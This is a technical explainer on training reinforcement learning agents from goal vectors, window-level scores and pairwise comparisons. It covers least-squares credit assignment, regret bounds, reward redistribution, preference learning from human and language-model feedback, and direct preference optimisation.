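On Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task, PPL reached 90% success after about 20,000 steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, needed 520,000 steps with the task's usual reward. On a simulated arm with gravity, a random payload and other disturbances, PPL succeeded 95.2% of the time, while the better of two conventional algorithms succeeded 9.8% of the time.

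Yang describes this as learning without any reward, but acknowledges that the coefficient is still a single number. The designer's formula computes it after every action, so it is effectively a handcrafted reward. PPL differs from usual reward-based training by judging each action only by its immediate coefficient, as if the discount factor were 0. When Yang gave PPO the same coefficients as rewards to add up over time, it landed successfully in only 0.1% of runs. This may be because an agent already at the reference has nothing more to gain, while an agent that lets a gap open as the reference moves can earn reward for closing it.

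Since the algorithm doesn't look ahead, the designer has to account for future consequences when setting the reference. For Lunar Lander, Yang calculated the reference from gravity, engine power and a safe touchdown speed. The designer also has to set the relative importance of errors, here by treating an error of 1 m/s in vertical speed as equal to an error of 0.5 m/s in sideways speed. The key quantity must respond to a single action, as speed does, so a count of faults over 15 minutes would not work.

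### One policy for many preferences

A radio controller from the telecoms company Ericsson takes an input closer to DFP's goal vector. In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) trained it to choose how densely to encode each packet of data. Dense encoding fits more data into the same radio capacity, but the packet is more likely to fail and need resending. The policy's input includes a preference vector $\omega$ whose weights add up to 1, so one neural network can make many different trade-offs.

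This agent still trains on rewards. After each transmission it receives a vector of two rewards. The first is the number of bits delivered, or zero if the packet fails, and the second is the negative of the radio resources used. The network learns a vector $Q(s,a,\omega)$ of the expected discounted total of each reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum $\omega^{\top}Q$. This selection rule resembles DFP's, but the training targets include the network's own estimates of future rewards.

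The operator states a goal in ordinary language, such as maximising throughput while guaranteeing 99.99% reliability for one service. A language model turns this goal into an optimisation problem. A search algorithm then adjusts the weights $\omega$ once a second in response to measured performance. The controller learns from rewards for single packets, while indicators measured over longer periods determine the weights. The operator can therefore set a minimum reliability, which a fixed weighted sum cannot guarantee.

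The search is useful because the right weights are not obvious. Throughput was highest with a weight of about 0.34 on bits delivered, while with a weight near 1, about 60% of transmissions failed. In a two-minute simulation, the reliable service exceeded its 99.99% target for 94% of the run. In another test, the operator asked for at least 7 Mbit/s for streaming users "whenever possible". When some users' signals were too poor for that rate, the language model lowered the target, and total throughput rose by 4.79%.

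### Choosing the weights

The prediction loss contains no objective, but someone still sets one by choosing the weights that make up the goal vector. For example, the controller in *Agentic World Modeling for 6G* (2025) forecasts a network's indicators under different allocations of radio capacity, then ranks the allocations by a reward that the operator specifies.

Even when the weights are set automatically, someone must still decide what the agent should achieve. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) reused a DFP agent in a harder version of Battle, where its usual weights made it too aggressive. They evolved a small network that sets the weights from the current measurements, and it significantly outperformed the fixed weights. Evolving it took 5,000 one-minute runs, compared with about 95,000 to train the original agent.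 To select the best networks, the researchers still had to choose a score, which counted kills and subtracted 100 for dying.

A linear goal also rules out some compromises. Suppose three actions are predicted to improve two measurements by (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With any positive weights, one of the extremes scores higher than the balanced option, so the agent never chooses the balanced one. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's framework allows other goal functions, but a network that minimises squared error predicts average changes, which may not be enough to evaluate them. An average of 0.5 violations could mean a 50% chance of one violation or a 10% chance of five, and an operator who wants windows with no violations would need to know which.

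### Measurements, data and horizon

The measurements have to cover everything that matters. *MRSch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) adapted DFP to decide which jobs a supercomputer should run next. Its measurements were the use of processors and of fast storage, and a formula gave more weight to whichever was in greater demand. Applying DFP directly caused severe "job starvation", in which large jobs wait indefinitely while smaller ones go ahead. High utilisation doesn't require every job to run, so the team added rules that favour older jobs and reserve resources for them. In simulations with real job records, the system reduced average waiting times by up to 48% compared with other methods.

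The agent also needs data on what different actions do. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on historical network data, and their controller accounts for the uncertainty in its forecasts. In simulations, it balanced energy savings against service quality better than reinforcement learning did, and an operator can change its objective without retraining. However, historical records mostly show a network under its existing rules, so they provide little evidence about actions that those rules never trigger.

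*RAN-JEPA* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training a model in stages. The model learned general patterns from 30 million records of ordinary operation, then learned the effects of putting cells to sleep from 90 days of controlled trials on four cells. It forecasts five indicators per cell over the next hour for each candidate plan, and a separate controller picks the plan. For cells next to a sleeping one, the model's errors were 97–100% as large as those from repeating the last 15-minute average. However, repeating the average gives the same forecast for every plan, so it can't help the controller choose between them. For about the same extra congestion, the controller achieved a sleep ratio of 17.4% with the model's forecasts and 8.5% with those of a simple rule.

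The agent therefore needs an accurate forecast of the differences between actions. Dosovitskiy and Koltun gave their network a separate part for predicting these differences, and without it the average score fell from 22.6 kills to 16.5.

Finally, an action's effects must appear within the prediction horizon. Amiranashvili and colleagues tested this by delaying the benefit of collecting a health kit. An eight-step delay, about a second, cut the scores of the simplified DFP and the better reinforcement learning algorithms by 30–70%, and with a 32-step delay every algorithm failed. The simplified DFP coped best with delays, but it did badly when the only useful reward came at the end of a run, scoring 43.3 against 75.9 for the best alternative. It handled rare rewards better. With a horizon of 32 steps, it matched the best alternative even when health kits were so scarce that a human player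 took 44 steps to get from one to the next.

Extending the horizon beyond 32 steps made the results worse, probably because totals over longer periods vary more, which hides the small differences between actions. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers another way to look further ahead. It learns a separate forecast for every horizon and builds the longer ones from the shorter ones. This method still requires a measurement at every step, but the operator records behind RAN-JEPA arrive every 15 minutes, so an agent that acts once a second would take 900 actions between measurements.

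## How can one score for a whole window teach single actions?

When one measurement covers hundreds of actions, the agent has to work out which of them caused a bad result. This is the credit assignment problem. Penalizing every action in a bad window equally would also penalize the good ones. The agent can tell good actions from bad by comparing many windows, because good actions also appear in windows with good results.

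### Working back from totals

Suppose a window's score is the sum of hidden rewards, one per step, and each reward depends only on the situation, meaning the state and the action the agent took in it. There are two situations, A and B. In one five-step window the agent meets A three times and B twice, and the window scores 8. In another it meets A once and B four times, and the window scores 6. If $a$ and $b$ are the hidden rewards, then

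$$3a + 2b = 8, \qquad a + 4b = 6$$

The second equation gives $a = 6 - 4b$. Putting this into the first gives $18 - 10b = 8$, so $b = 1$ and $a = 2$. The agent now has a reward for every step, although it never observed one, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use these rewards.

Real scores are noisy. Suppose a third window has two visits to A and three to B, and scores 7.6 when these values predict 7. No pair of values now fits all three windows exactly, so we use least squares to find the pair with the smallest total squared error, $a = 2.04$ and $b = 1.04$. The noise averages out as we add more windows.

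The method fails if the mix of situations never changes. If every window has three visits to A and two to B and scores 8, the agent has only the equation $3a + 2b = 8$, which (2, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 2.5) all satisfy. A longer window with six visits to A and four to B would score 16, which gives the same equation doubled. This can easily happen in practice because an agent that has settled on one policy tends to produce similar windows. The agent has to vary its behaviour deliberately to learn the value of each situation.

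### What the agent loses by seeing only totals

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, built a full learning algorithm on this idea. The agent gets one total at the end of each run, along with a record of the states it visited and the actions it took. For run $k$, it counts how often each state-action pair occurred. These counts form row $k$ of a matrix $D$, and the run's total is entry $k$ of a vector $v$. The estimated rewards are

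$$\hat r = (D^{\top} D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^{\top} v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. With $\lambda = 0$ this would be ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ pulls the estimates slightly towards zero, which guarantees a single answer even when the counts never vary. The answer may still be wrong. For the repeated windows above, a very small $\lambda$ gives about 1.85 for A and 1.23 for B.

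To make the agent vary its behaviour, the algorithm adds random noise to the estimates before each run, with more noise where the counts leave the rewards uncertain. The agent then follows the policy that would be best if the noisy estimates were correct. This technique is called Thompson sampling. If the agent also has to learn how the system responds to its actions, the algorithm adds a bonus for state-action pairs the agent has rarely tried.

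Theorists judge such algorithms by their regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ runs because it did not follow the best policy from the start:

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*} - V^{\pi_k} \right)$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the expected total of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in run $k$. Efroni and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

$$R(K) \le \tilde{O}\left( S^{2} A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K} \right)$$

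where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It also assumes that $SA$ is at least $H$. Dividing by $K$ shows that the average loss per run shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so four times as many runs halve it.

With a reward after every step, the best possible bound is about $H\sqrt{SAK}$. The bound for totals is larger by a factor of $S^{3/2} A \sqrt{H}$, which is about 500 for a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 16 steps. These are guarantees, and the agents' actual losses may differ by much less. Efroni and colleagues attribute a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$ in this gap to Thompson sampling, which they chose because their more efficient alternative requires solving an intractable optimisation problem before each run.

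Later work shows that how much harder it is to learn from one score per window depends on the setting. Du and Mannor divide each run into $m$ equal segments with one signal each. They found that the number of segments hardly matters when the signal is a sum. If the agent already knows how the system responds to actions, the best achievable regret does not depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors.

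In two other results, having only a total for each run increases the regret or the number of runs needed by about a factor of $H$. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let the hidden costs change arbitrarily from run to run. With known dynamics, the best achievable regret is $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ from totals and $H\sqrt{SAK}$ from per-step costs. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recorded runs, and they attribute one factor of $H$ to having a single label per run. Du and Mannor's result probably differs because they assume independent noise at each step, which partly cancels in a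 sum, while Ren and Xie allow the label for a whole run to be much noisier.

Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm also shows that an agent can assign credit without estimating step rewards. For each action available in a state at a given step, it estimates the average total cost of the runs in which the agent took that action there. Suppose the average is 40 for one action and 37 for another. Both averages include costs from before the choice, but the choice can't affect those costs, so on average they are the same for both actions. The difference of 3 must come from the action and what followed it.

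Yes-or-no signals are much worse than sums. In Du and Mannor's model, the probability of a "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the segment's hidden total. Totals of 10 and 9 give a "yes" 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, so the agent can hardly tell them apart. Totals of 1 and 0 give 73% and 50%. Shorter segments keep the totals in the range where the answers vary. The regret bound contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $m$ is the number of segments, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of a step reward. Du and Mannor proved that an exponential factor of this kind is unavoidable. For a run of 100 steps with rewards of up to 0.1, the factor is about 148 with one answer per run and 1.6 with ten.

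Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in very large state spaces. They also let the algorithm choose where to divide each run, and got their best guarantee from equal segments. So an operator whose equipment reports at fixed intervals may not lose much by being unable to choose the boundaries.

All of these methods need a record of what the agent did. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) proves that if the agent sees only the total, without this record, regret must grow exponentially with the length of the run. A network operator who stores 15-minute totals but discards the controller's log loses the information that makes credit assignment practical.

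### Learning a reward from a performance metric

Least squares assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards, which is not true of a success rate or a percentile. LR4GPM (Learning Rewards for Global Performance Metric), the method of Qian and colleagues, accepts a wider range of scores. The designer supplies an overall metric of the form

$$\max_{\pi} \; \rho\big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nu(\eta)] \big)$$

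where $\eta$ is a trajectory and $\nu$ measures it with one or more numbers. The expectation averages these measurements over the trajectories that the policy produces, and $\rho$ combines the averages into one score. The function $\nu$ can be any calculation on a trajectory, such as a ratio or a yes-or-no test. The function $\rho$ has to be differentiable, and the designer has to know its form.

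LR4GPM starts with recorded trajectories from a policy that acts at random. It then alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, it fits a reward network, a neural network $r_\psi$ that gives each step one or more rewards. The algorithm samples $n$ groups of recorded trajectories, $B_1, \dots, B_n$, and calculates the true metric for each group. It then adjusts the network and a polynomial $\hat\rho_\xi$ to reduce the average squared error:

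$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left( \rho\Big(\tfrac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{\eta\in B_k}\nu(\eta)\Big) - \hat\rho_\xi\Big(\tfrac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{\eta\in B_k} r_\psi(\eta)\Big) \right)^{2}$$

Here $r_\psi(\eta)$ is the learned return, the discounted sum of the network's rewards over the trajectory. The polynomial can express some of what a sum alone can't.

In the second phase, the algorithm holds the rewards and polynomial fixed and trains the policy with PPO. PPO credits an action if the learned return that follows it, after passing through the polynomial, is higher than expected. The improved policy then produces new trajectories, and the first phase begins again. The learned reward only has to be accurate enough around the current policy to improve it.

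The alternation is unstable because the policy is chasing a reward that keeps changing, and the reward network is learning from data that keep changing. Qian and colleagues added several remedies:

- The policy trains on a mixture of the current reward network and an older copy, which smooths out sudden changes.
- The reward network learns at least as fast as the critic, the part of PPO that predicts returns, and the critic learns at least as fast as the policy.
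- At the end of each round the algorithm makes several alternative updates to the policy (8 or 16 in the experiments), tests each on the true metric and keeps the best.
- When it samples groups of trajectories, it discards the worst. In the driving experiment it kept the best 64 of 84 groups.
- If the network gives each step several rewards, an extra term in the loss pushes them apart so that they don't all measure the same thing.

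In the driving task, the researchers removed four of these remedies (all but the learning-rate rule) one at a time, and performance fell each time.

They tested LR4GPM on three kinds of task, repeating the final runs with 20 random seeds. The first was MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies. The metric was the total of each task's usual rewards. LR4GPM was not given the individual rewards, while ordinary PPO received them at every step. After a million steps of training, LR4GPM came close to PPO on three walking and running tasks, with the largest gap on Walker2D. It did better than PPO on Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target. Qian and colleagues describe Reacher's reward as sparse and conclude that their method can be superior in sparse tasks. But their formula for that reward subtracts the distance to the target, which gives guidance at every step,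 so the result is little evidence about sparse rewards.

The second test used Iroko, a simulated data centre in which the agent sets how much bandwidth each computer may use. The metric was log(throughput) − log(delay). Iroko's designers had written their own per-step reward:

$$\sum_{i} \left[ \frac{bw_i}{bw_{\max}} - \omega\left(\frac{q_i}{q_{\max}}\right)^{2} \right] - \text{std}$$

The reward increases with the use of bandwidth $bw_i$ and penalises long queues $q_i$ and unequal allocations, the latter through their standard deviation. The researchers tried several values of $\omega$ and kept the best. LR4GPM learned slightly more slowly than PPO with this reward, but still scored higher on the metric after a million steps.

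The third test used SMARTS, a driving simulator from a 2020 competition. The metric was

$$0.4\,A\left(1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}\right) + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{C}{W}\right) + 0.5\,\frac{D}{L}$$

where $A$ is the share of runs without a serious error such as a crash, $B$ the average time taken, $C$ the average distance from the centre of the lane, and $D$ the average distance driven along the route. $B_{\max}$, $W$ and $L$ are the time limit, half the road's width and the length of the route. Because safety multiplies speed, saving a tenth of the time limit adds 0.04 to the score of an agent that never crashes and 0.02 to that of an agent that crashes half the time. The value of driving faster at one moment therefore depends on how the agent behaves in other runs. LR4GPM beat PPO agents trained with the handcrafted rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up. It also beat a version that learned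 a single reward per step, and a simpler method that adjusts the policy directly from the metric.

These results are good evidence that a learned reward can match one tuned by experts. But they cover only short windows, since the trajectories in all three tests were 32 to 64 steps long. Each application also needed a search over the algorithm's many settings, which replaces some of the trial and error of handcrafting a reward.

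LR4GPM removes the need to design a reward, but the policy still trains on one after every step. The designer also still decides what matters, for example through the weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in the driving task's metric.

### When the actions in a window interact

Sometimes an action has no fixed value because its effect depends on the other actions in the window. Suppose a health app sends prompts to go for a walk. One prompt raises a person's motivation that day by 2 points, two raise it by 3, and three raise it by only 2 because the person is getting annoyed. No single value per prompt fits these figures. But if the state includes the number of prompts already sent that day, the first prompt is worth 2, the second 1 and the third −1, and these values add up to the day's total.

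*Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The app decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, but the only reward is the user's "commitment to being active", which a survey measures once a day. The paper calls each day a bag of five decision times.

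They began by using expert knowledge to draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. In this graph, a suggestion affects the daily outcome in two ways. It can increase the user's steps in the next 30 minutes, which raises commitment. But frequent notifications reduce engagement with the app, which lowers commitment on later days.

The graph shows what the agent has to remember. At each decision, the state contains:

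- the previous day's commitment and engagement
- the step counts that followed each earlier decision that day
- which of those decisions led to a suggestion
- the user's step count in the 30 minutes before the current decision

Given this state and the current action, nothing else in the user's history helps predict future outcomes. Gao and colleagues proved that no other choice of state that fits their framework allows a better policy. The step counts matter because they show whether the user took a walk after a suggestion or ignored it, which should affect decisions later in the day.

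With this state, the researchers don't have to split the daily outcome at all. The first four decisions get a reward of 0 and the fifth gets the day's outcome. The agent learns the value of each decision from the value of the one after it:

$$Q_5(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \bar\gamma \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_{k+1}(s',a')\big] \;\text{ for } k < 5$$

Here $R$ is the day's outcome, $s'$ is the state at the next decision, and the discount $\bar\gamma$ applies only between days. Credit passes from the evening back to the morning, and from each day to the one before.

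The team tested this on simulated users based on 42 participants in an earlier HeartSteps trial. They simulated each user for 252 days and repeated the experiment 100 times. One comparison method chose all five actions in the morning, so it couldn't respond to what happened during the day. Another treated each day as separate, so it did not account for how annoying the user one day affected the following days. A third maximised the step count right after each decision.

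The new method earned the highest average total in six of seven versions of the simulation, and its advantage was clearest where suggestions did more harm to engagement. In the seventh, suggestions were so beneficial that the best policy was to send one almost every time, and simpler methods did about as well. In three versions the researchers broke assumptions in the causal graph, and the method still did better than the others. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how well it would work with real people.

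Some interactions are much harder to learn. Ren and Xie studied a score of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, which an operator might use to record whether a window had no faults. For example, suppose a combination lock has 20 steps with two options at each. An agent that tries options at random opens the lock in about one run in a million, and a failed run doesn't show which step was wrong. A reward at each step would reveal the right options almost immediately. Ren and Xie proved that learning such a goal from recorded outcomes can require on the order of $2^H$ runs for a task with $H$ steps, even when the records include every individual action often enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies a gap between outcome-only and per-step feedback, for agents that explore as they learn. An operator who has a choice should therefore give the agent the number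 of faults, not just whether there were any.

### Spreading a score over its window

Reward redistribution is a more direct way to use a window's score. An algorithm divides the score among the steps, and the agent trains on the pieces. For online advertising, *EBaReT* (2025) trains a network to rate each step and then divides the total in proportion to the ratings:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{\phi_t}{\sum_{j \in B} \phi_j}\,R_B$$

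where $\phi_t$ is a positive weight that grows with the rating of step $t$ and $R_B$ is the total for window $B$. If three steps have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and the total is 12, they receive 2, 4 and 6. *RED* (2024) uses a different rule for language models, which normally get one score for a complete answer. Each word or part of a word receives the change in the predicted score when the model adds it. If the predictions run 0, 2, 5, 4, the pieces are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final score of 4.

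Both rules rely on return equivalence, a principle *RED* takes from Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019). If two versions of a task differ only in how they distribute rewards over time, and every policy has the same expected return in both, then the same policy is best in both. Redistributed rewards that always add up to the original score meet this condition as long as the return is an undiscounted sum.

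When a window's score is redistributed over its steps, discounting can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy produces five-step windows that score 10 and another produces windows that score 11. If the agent receives each score at the end of the window, the second policy looks better. But suppose the redistribution puts the first policy's 10 on the first step and the second policy's 11 on the last step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 11 is worth only 7.2 at the start of the window, so the first policy looks better. HeartSteps avoids this problem by not discounting within a day.

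Redistributing the score can preserve the best policy without speeding up learning. Putting the whole score on the last step preserves the best policy but does not help the agent learn. A good redistribution has to credit the steps that produced the score, and some researchers give up the guarantee of preserving the best policy to look for a method that does this.

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) presents ARES, which trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a run's total from its states and actions. A transformer calculates attention weights, which determine how much each part of its input contributes to the output. To find the reward for one step, ARES blocks the final attention to every other step and uses the resulting output. These rewards don't have to add up to the total, and Holmes and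 Chi say that only the practical results justify the method.

They tested ARES in 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, giving the agent's true score only at the end of each run. With data from an agent that was learning the task, ARES produced strong results in ten combinations, not far below those of agents that saw the true reward at every step. It did poorly on HalfCheetah with both algorithms and on Swimmer with one. With small sets of data from random behaviour, it beat training on the delayed score in seven combinations, made little difference in four and did worse in two. For the walking robot Hopper, the random data covered only 2,000 steps.

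Without the guarantee, a small error can ruin the policy. In one environment, a grid with a cliff, Holmes and Chi gave the agent a bonus of 100 for reaching the goal. If a redistribution method mistakenly rewarded another square, the agent would return to it forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, a mistaken reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, more than the 88 points needed to solve the task. Holmes and Chi found that methods built on LSTMs, an older type of network, had this problem.

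*AttnSR* (2026) applies attention to language-model agents that carry out long tasks. It traces attention backwards from the agent's last step to find the earlier steps that the model drew on most. These steps get a bonus if the run did better than the recent average and a penalty if it did worse. The agent keeps its original reward for the outcome, $R$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the extra rewards add up to

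$$B = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the running average and $C$, also between 0 and 1, measures how clear the attention pattern is. The return is now $R + B$, so the best policy can change. Suppose $\bar R$ is 0.5. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with clear attention ($C = 1$) gets 1.125 for a success and −0.125 for a failure, an average of 0.875. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time with unclear attention ($C = 0$) averages 0.85. The less successful policy gets the higher return.

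The method helped on one of three benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8 out of 274. A control that gave later steps more credit regardless of attention reached 92.3%, so the choice of steps mattered. On science tasks, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On online shopping, the success rate rose slightly while the average score fell.

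Both teams judged their agents by the original score. Anyone who uses redistribution without the guarantee has to do the same, because the agent's return can rise while the window's score falls.

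## How do comparisons between windows train a policy?

Every method in the previous section needs a score for each window, and an operator may not have one. The windows (4.6, 2, 2) and (3.6, 0, 1) from the first section have no overall score until someone decides how heavily to weigh a violation. But an engineer who knows the network may still be able to say which of the two she prefers, and enough of these comparisons can train a policy.

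People often find it easier to compare than to score. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving, where saying which of two drives was safer is more natural than giving one of them 7.3 out of 10. Scoring also requires a scale that means the same thing to every rater on every day.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that in some tasks people could compare one- to two-second video clips of an agent more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Judging a pair of clips took hardly any longer than judging a pair of single moments and helped the agent much more.

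### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison shows which window is better but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, works out the size of the gap from how often one window wins. It gives windows A and B hidden scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, and assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the judge prefers A. If A scores 2 more than B, then $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135 and A wins with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same answers as 103 and 101.

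This is the same curve as in the previous section's model of yes-or-no signals, where totals of 10 and 9 were almost impossible to tell apart. Comparing those two windows directly gives a gap of 1, and the better window wins 73% of the time.

An algorithm adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Each answer adds $-\log P$ to the loss, where $P$ is the model's probability for that answer. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the loss is 0.13 when the judge picks A and 2.13 when the judge picks B, so unlikely answers have the most influence. If A wins 88% of many comparisons, the fitted gap is about 2.

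### Fitting a reward, then optimising it

Christiano and colleagues used this model to train control agents. A neural network gives each step a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ based on the observation and the action, and a clip's score is the sum of its step rewards. Two processes run in parallel: one fits the reward network to people's comparisons of clips, and the other trains the policy on the network's rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The improved policy produces new clips, people compare some of them, and the reward network learns from their answers. As in the previous section, the method infers hidden step rewards, but it uses comparisons instead of totals.

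People could also call two clips equal. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the algorithm dropped the pair. The researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the better clip's chance of being chosen at 95%. Without this assumption, the model would assign almost no probability to a careless click on a very unequal pair, and fitting that click would distort the rewards.

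The team tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the true reward from the agent. People answered a typical question in three to five seconds. The agent learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, which covered less than 1% of its experience. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, a task for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward.

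### A language model judges the traffic

Collecting hours of human judgement is practical for one robot but not for every junction in a city. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) gave the comparisons to a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, and asked it to weigh several objectives at once.

The experiments used one four-way junction simulated in SUMO, a standard traffic simulator. Every five seconds, the agent gave a green light to one of four movements, such as left turns from the north and south. In the first experiment, each east-west lane carried 600 vehicles an hour and each north-south lane 200. The operator's goal was to reduce carbon emissions with little or no loss of throughput, the number of vehicles that get through the junction.

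A fixed template turned each segment of traffic into text, with the density and queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that had passed and the grams of carbon emitted. The prompt put the language model in the role of a traffic supervisor and listed the objectives and the overall goal. The model then worked in steps:

- It described each segment separately, including how well the segment met the goal.
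- It compared the two segments.
- It answered 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 if it was unsure or saw no difference.

The team discarded the zeros, which made up 44% of the answers, and fitted three reward networks to the rest with the Bradley-Terry model. After every 5,000 simulation steps, they drew 5,120 random pairs and sent the language model the 1,024 pairs on which the three networks disagreed most. The DQN algorithm trained the policy. Whenever the reward networks changed, the system recalculated the rewards for all stored experience.

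The main baseline was a DQN agent whose handcrafted reward was a weighted sum of throughput and emissions. The researchers tried nine weights and kept the best. That agent emitted about 60 grams of carbon per second, compared with about 65 for the agent trained on comparisons, and throughput was similar. The comparison-trained agent did better than agents that pursued only throughput or only emissions, though it learned more slowly for the first 20,000 steps, probably because its reward kept changing.

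Each run used about 20,000 comparisons, which the researchers estimated would take 1–2 million tokens (word fragments) and cost 10 to 20 US cents. That is at most 100 tokens per comparison, which seems too few for prompts of this kind, but even ten times as many would cost only a dollar or two. The language model therefore replaced the search over weights cheaply, but the result was about 8% worse on emissions.

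A second experiment tested whether the prompt could change the agent's priorities. Traffic was equal in all directions, so more green time for north-south traffic meant less for east-west traffic. When the model was prompted for balance, throughput was almost equal. North-south traffic's share rose to 58% when the model was prompted to prioritise it because of buses, and to 77% when prompted to ensure high north-south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles.

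The prompt's wording acted as a weight, but an operator would have no way to predict 58% or 77% from a mention of buses or emergency vehicles. To get 65%, they would have to try different prompts and retrain the agent each time.

### Dropping the reward network

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed it for language models, where the state $s$ is a user's prompt and the action $a$ is a complete answer.

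The derivation starts from the second stage of the usual method. Training there normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before this training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

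$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(s)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Calculating $Z(s)$ means summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

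$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both actions belong to the same state, $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the same for both and cancels. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

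where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Everything in it comes from the two policies and the recorded comparisons.

Suppose that in a certain state a reference policy raises a slice's bandwidth 20% of the time and otherwise keeps it the same, while operators who compare the two actions prefer raising it 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the odds of raising by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the trained policy raises the bandwidth half the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies the odds by 16, so the policy raises it 80% of the time.

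The gap of 1.39 can be recovered from $\beta$ and the two policies, so the term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model can take this form, apart from a term that depends only on the state and changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. In theory, DPO finds the same policy as fitting a reward and then maximising it with the penalty. It removes a neural network and a training stage, but it still optimises the policy for a reward, which now comes from whoever made the comparisons.

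### From prompts to control

DPO needs two actions from the same state, but two windows from a live network rarely start with the same traffic. According to Zhang and Ying in *Sign-SZPO*, the exact solution behind DPO also holds only for single decisions and for systems in which each action determines the next state. A language model meets this condition because each new word is added to the text. A network's next state depends partly on chance, so one window may beat another only because fewer people were online.

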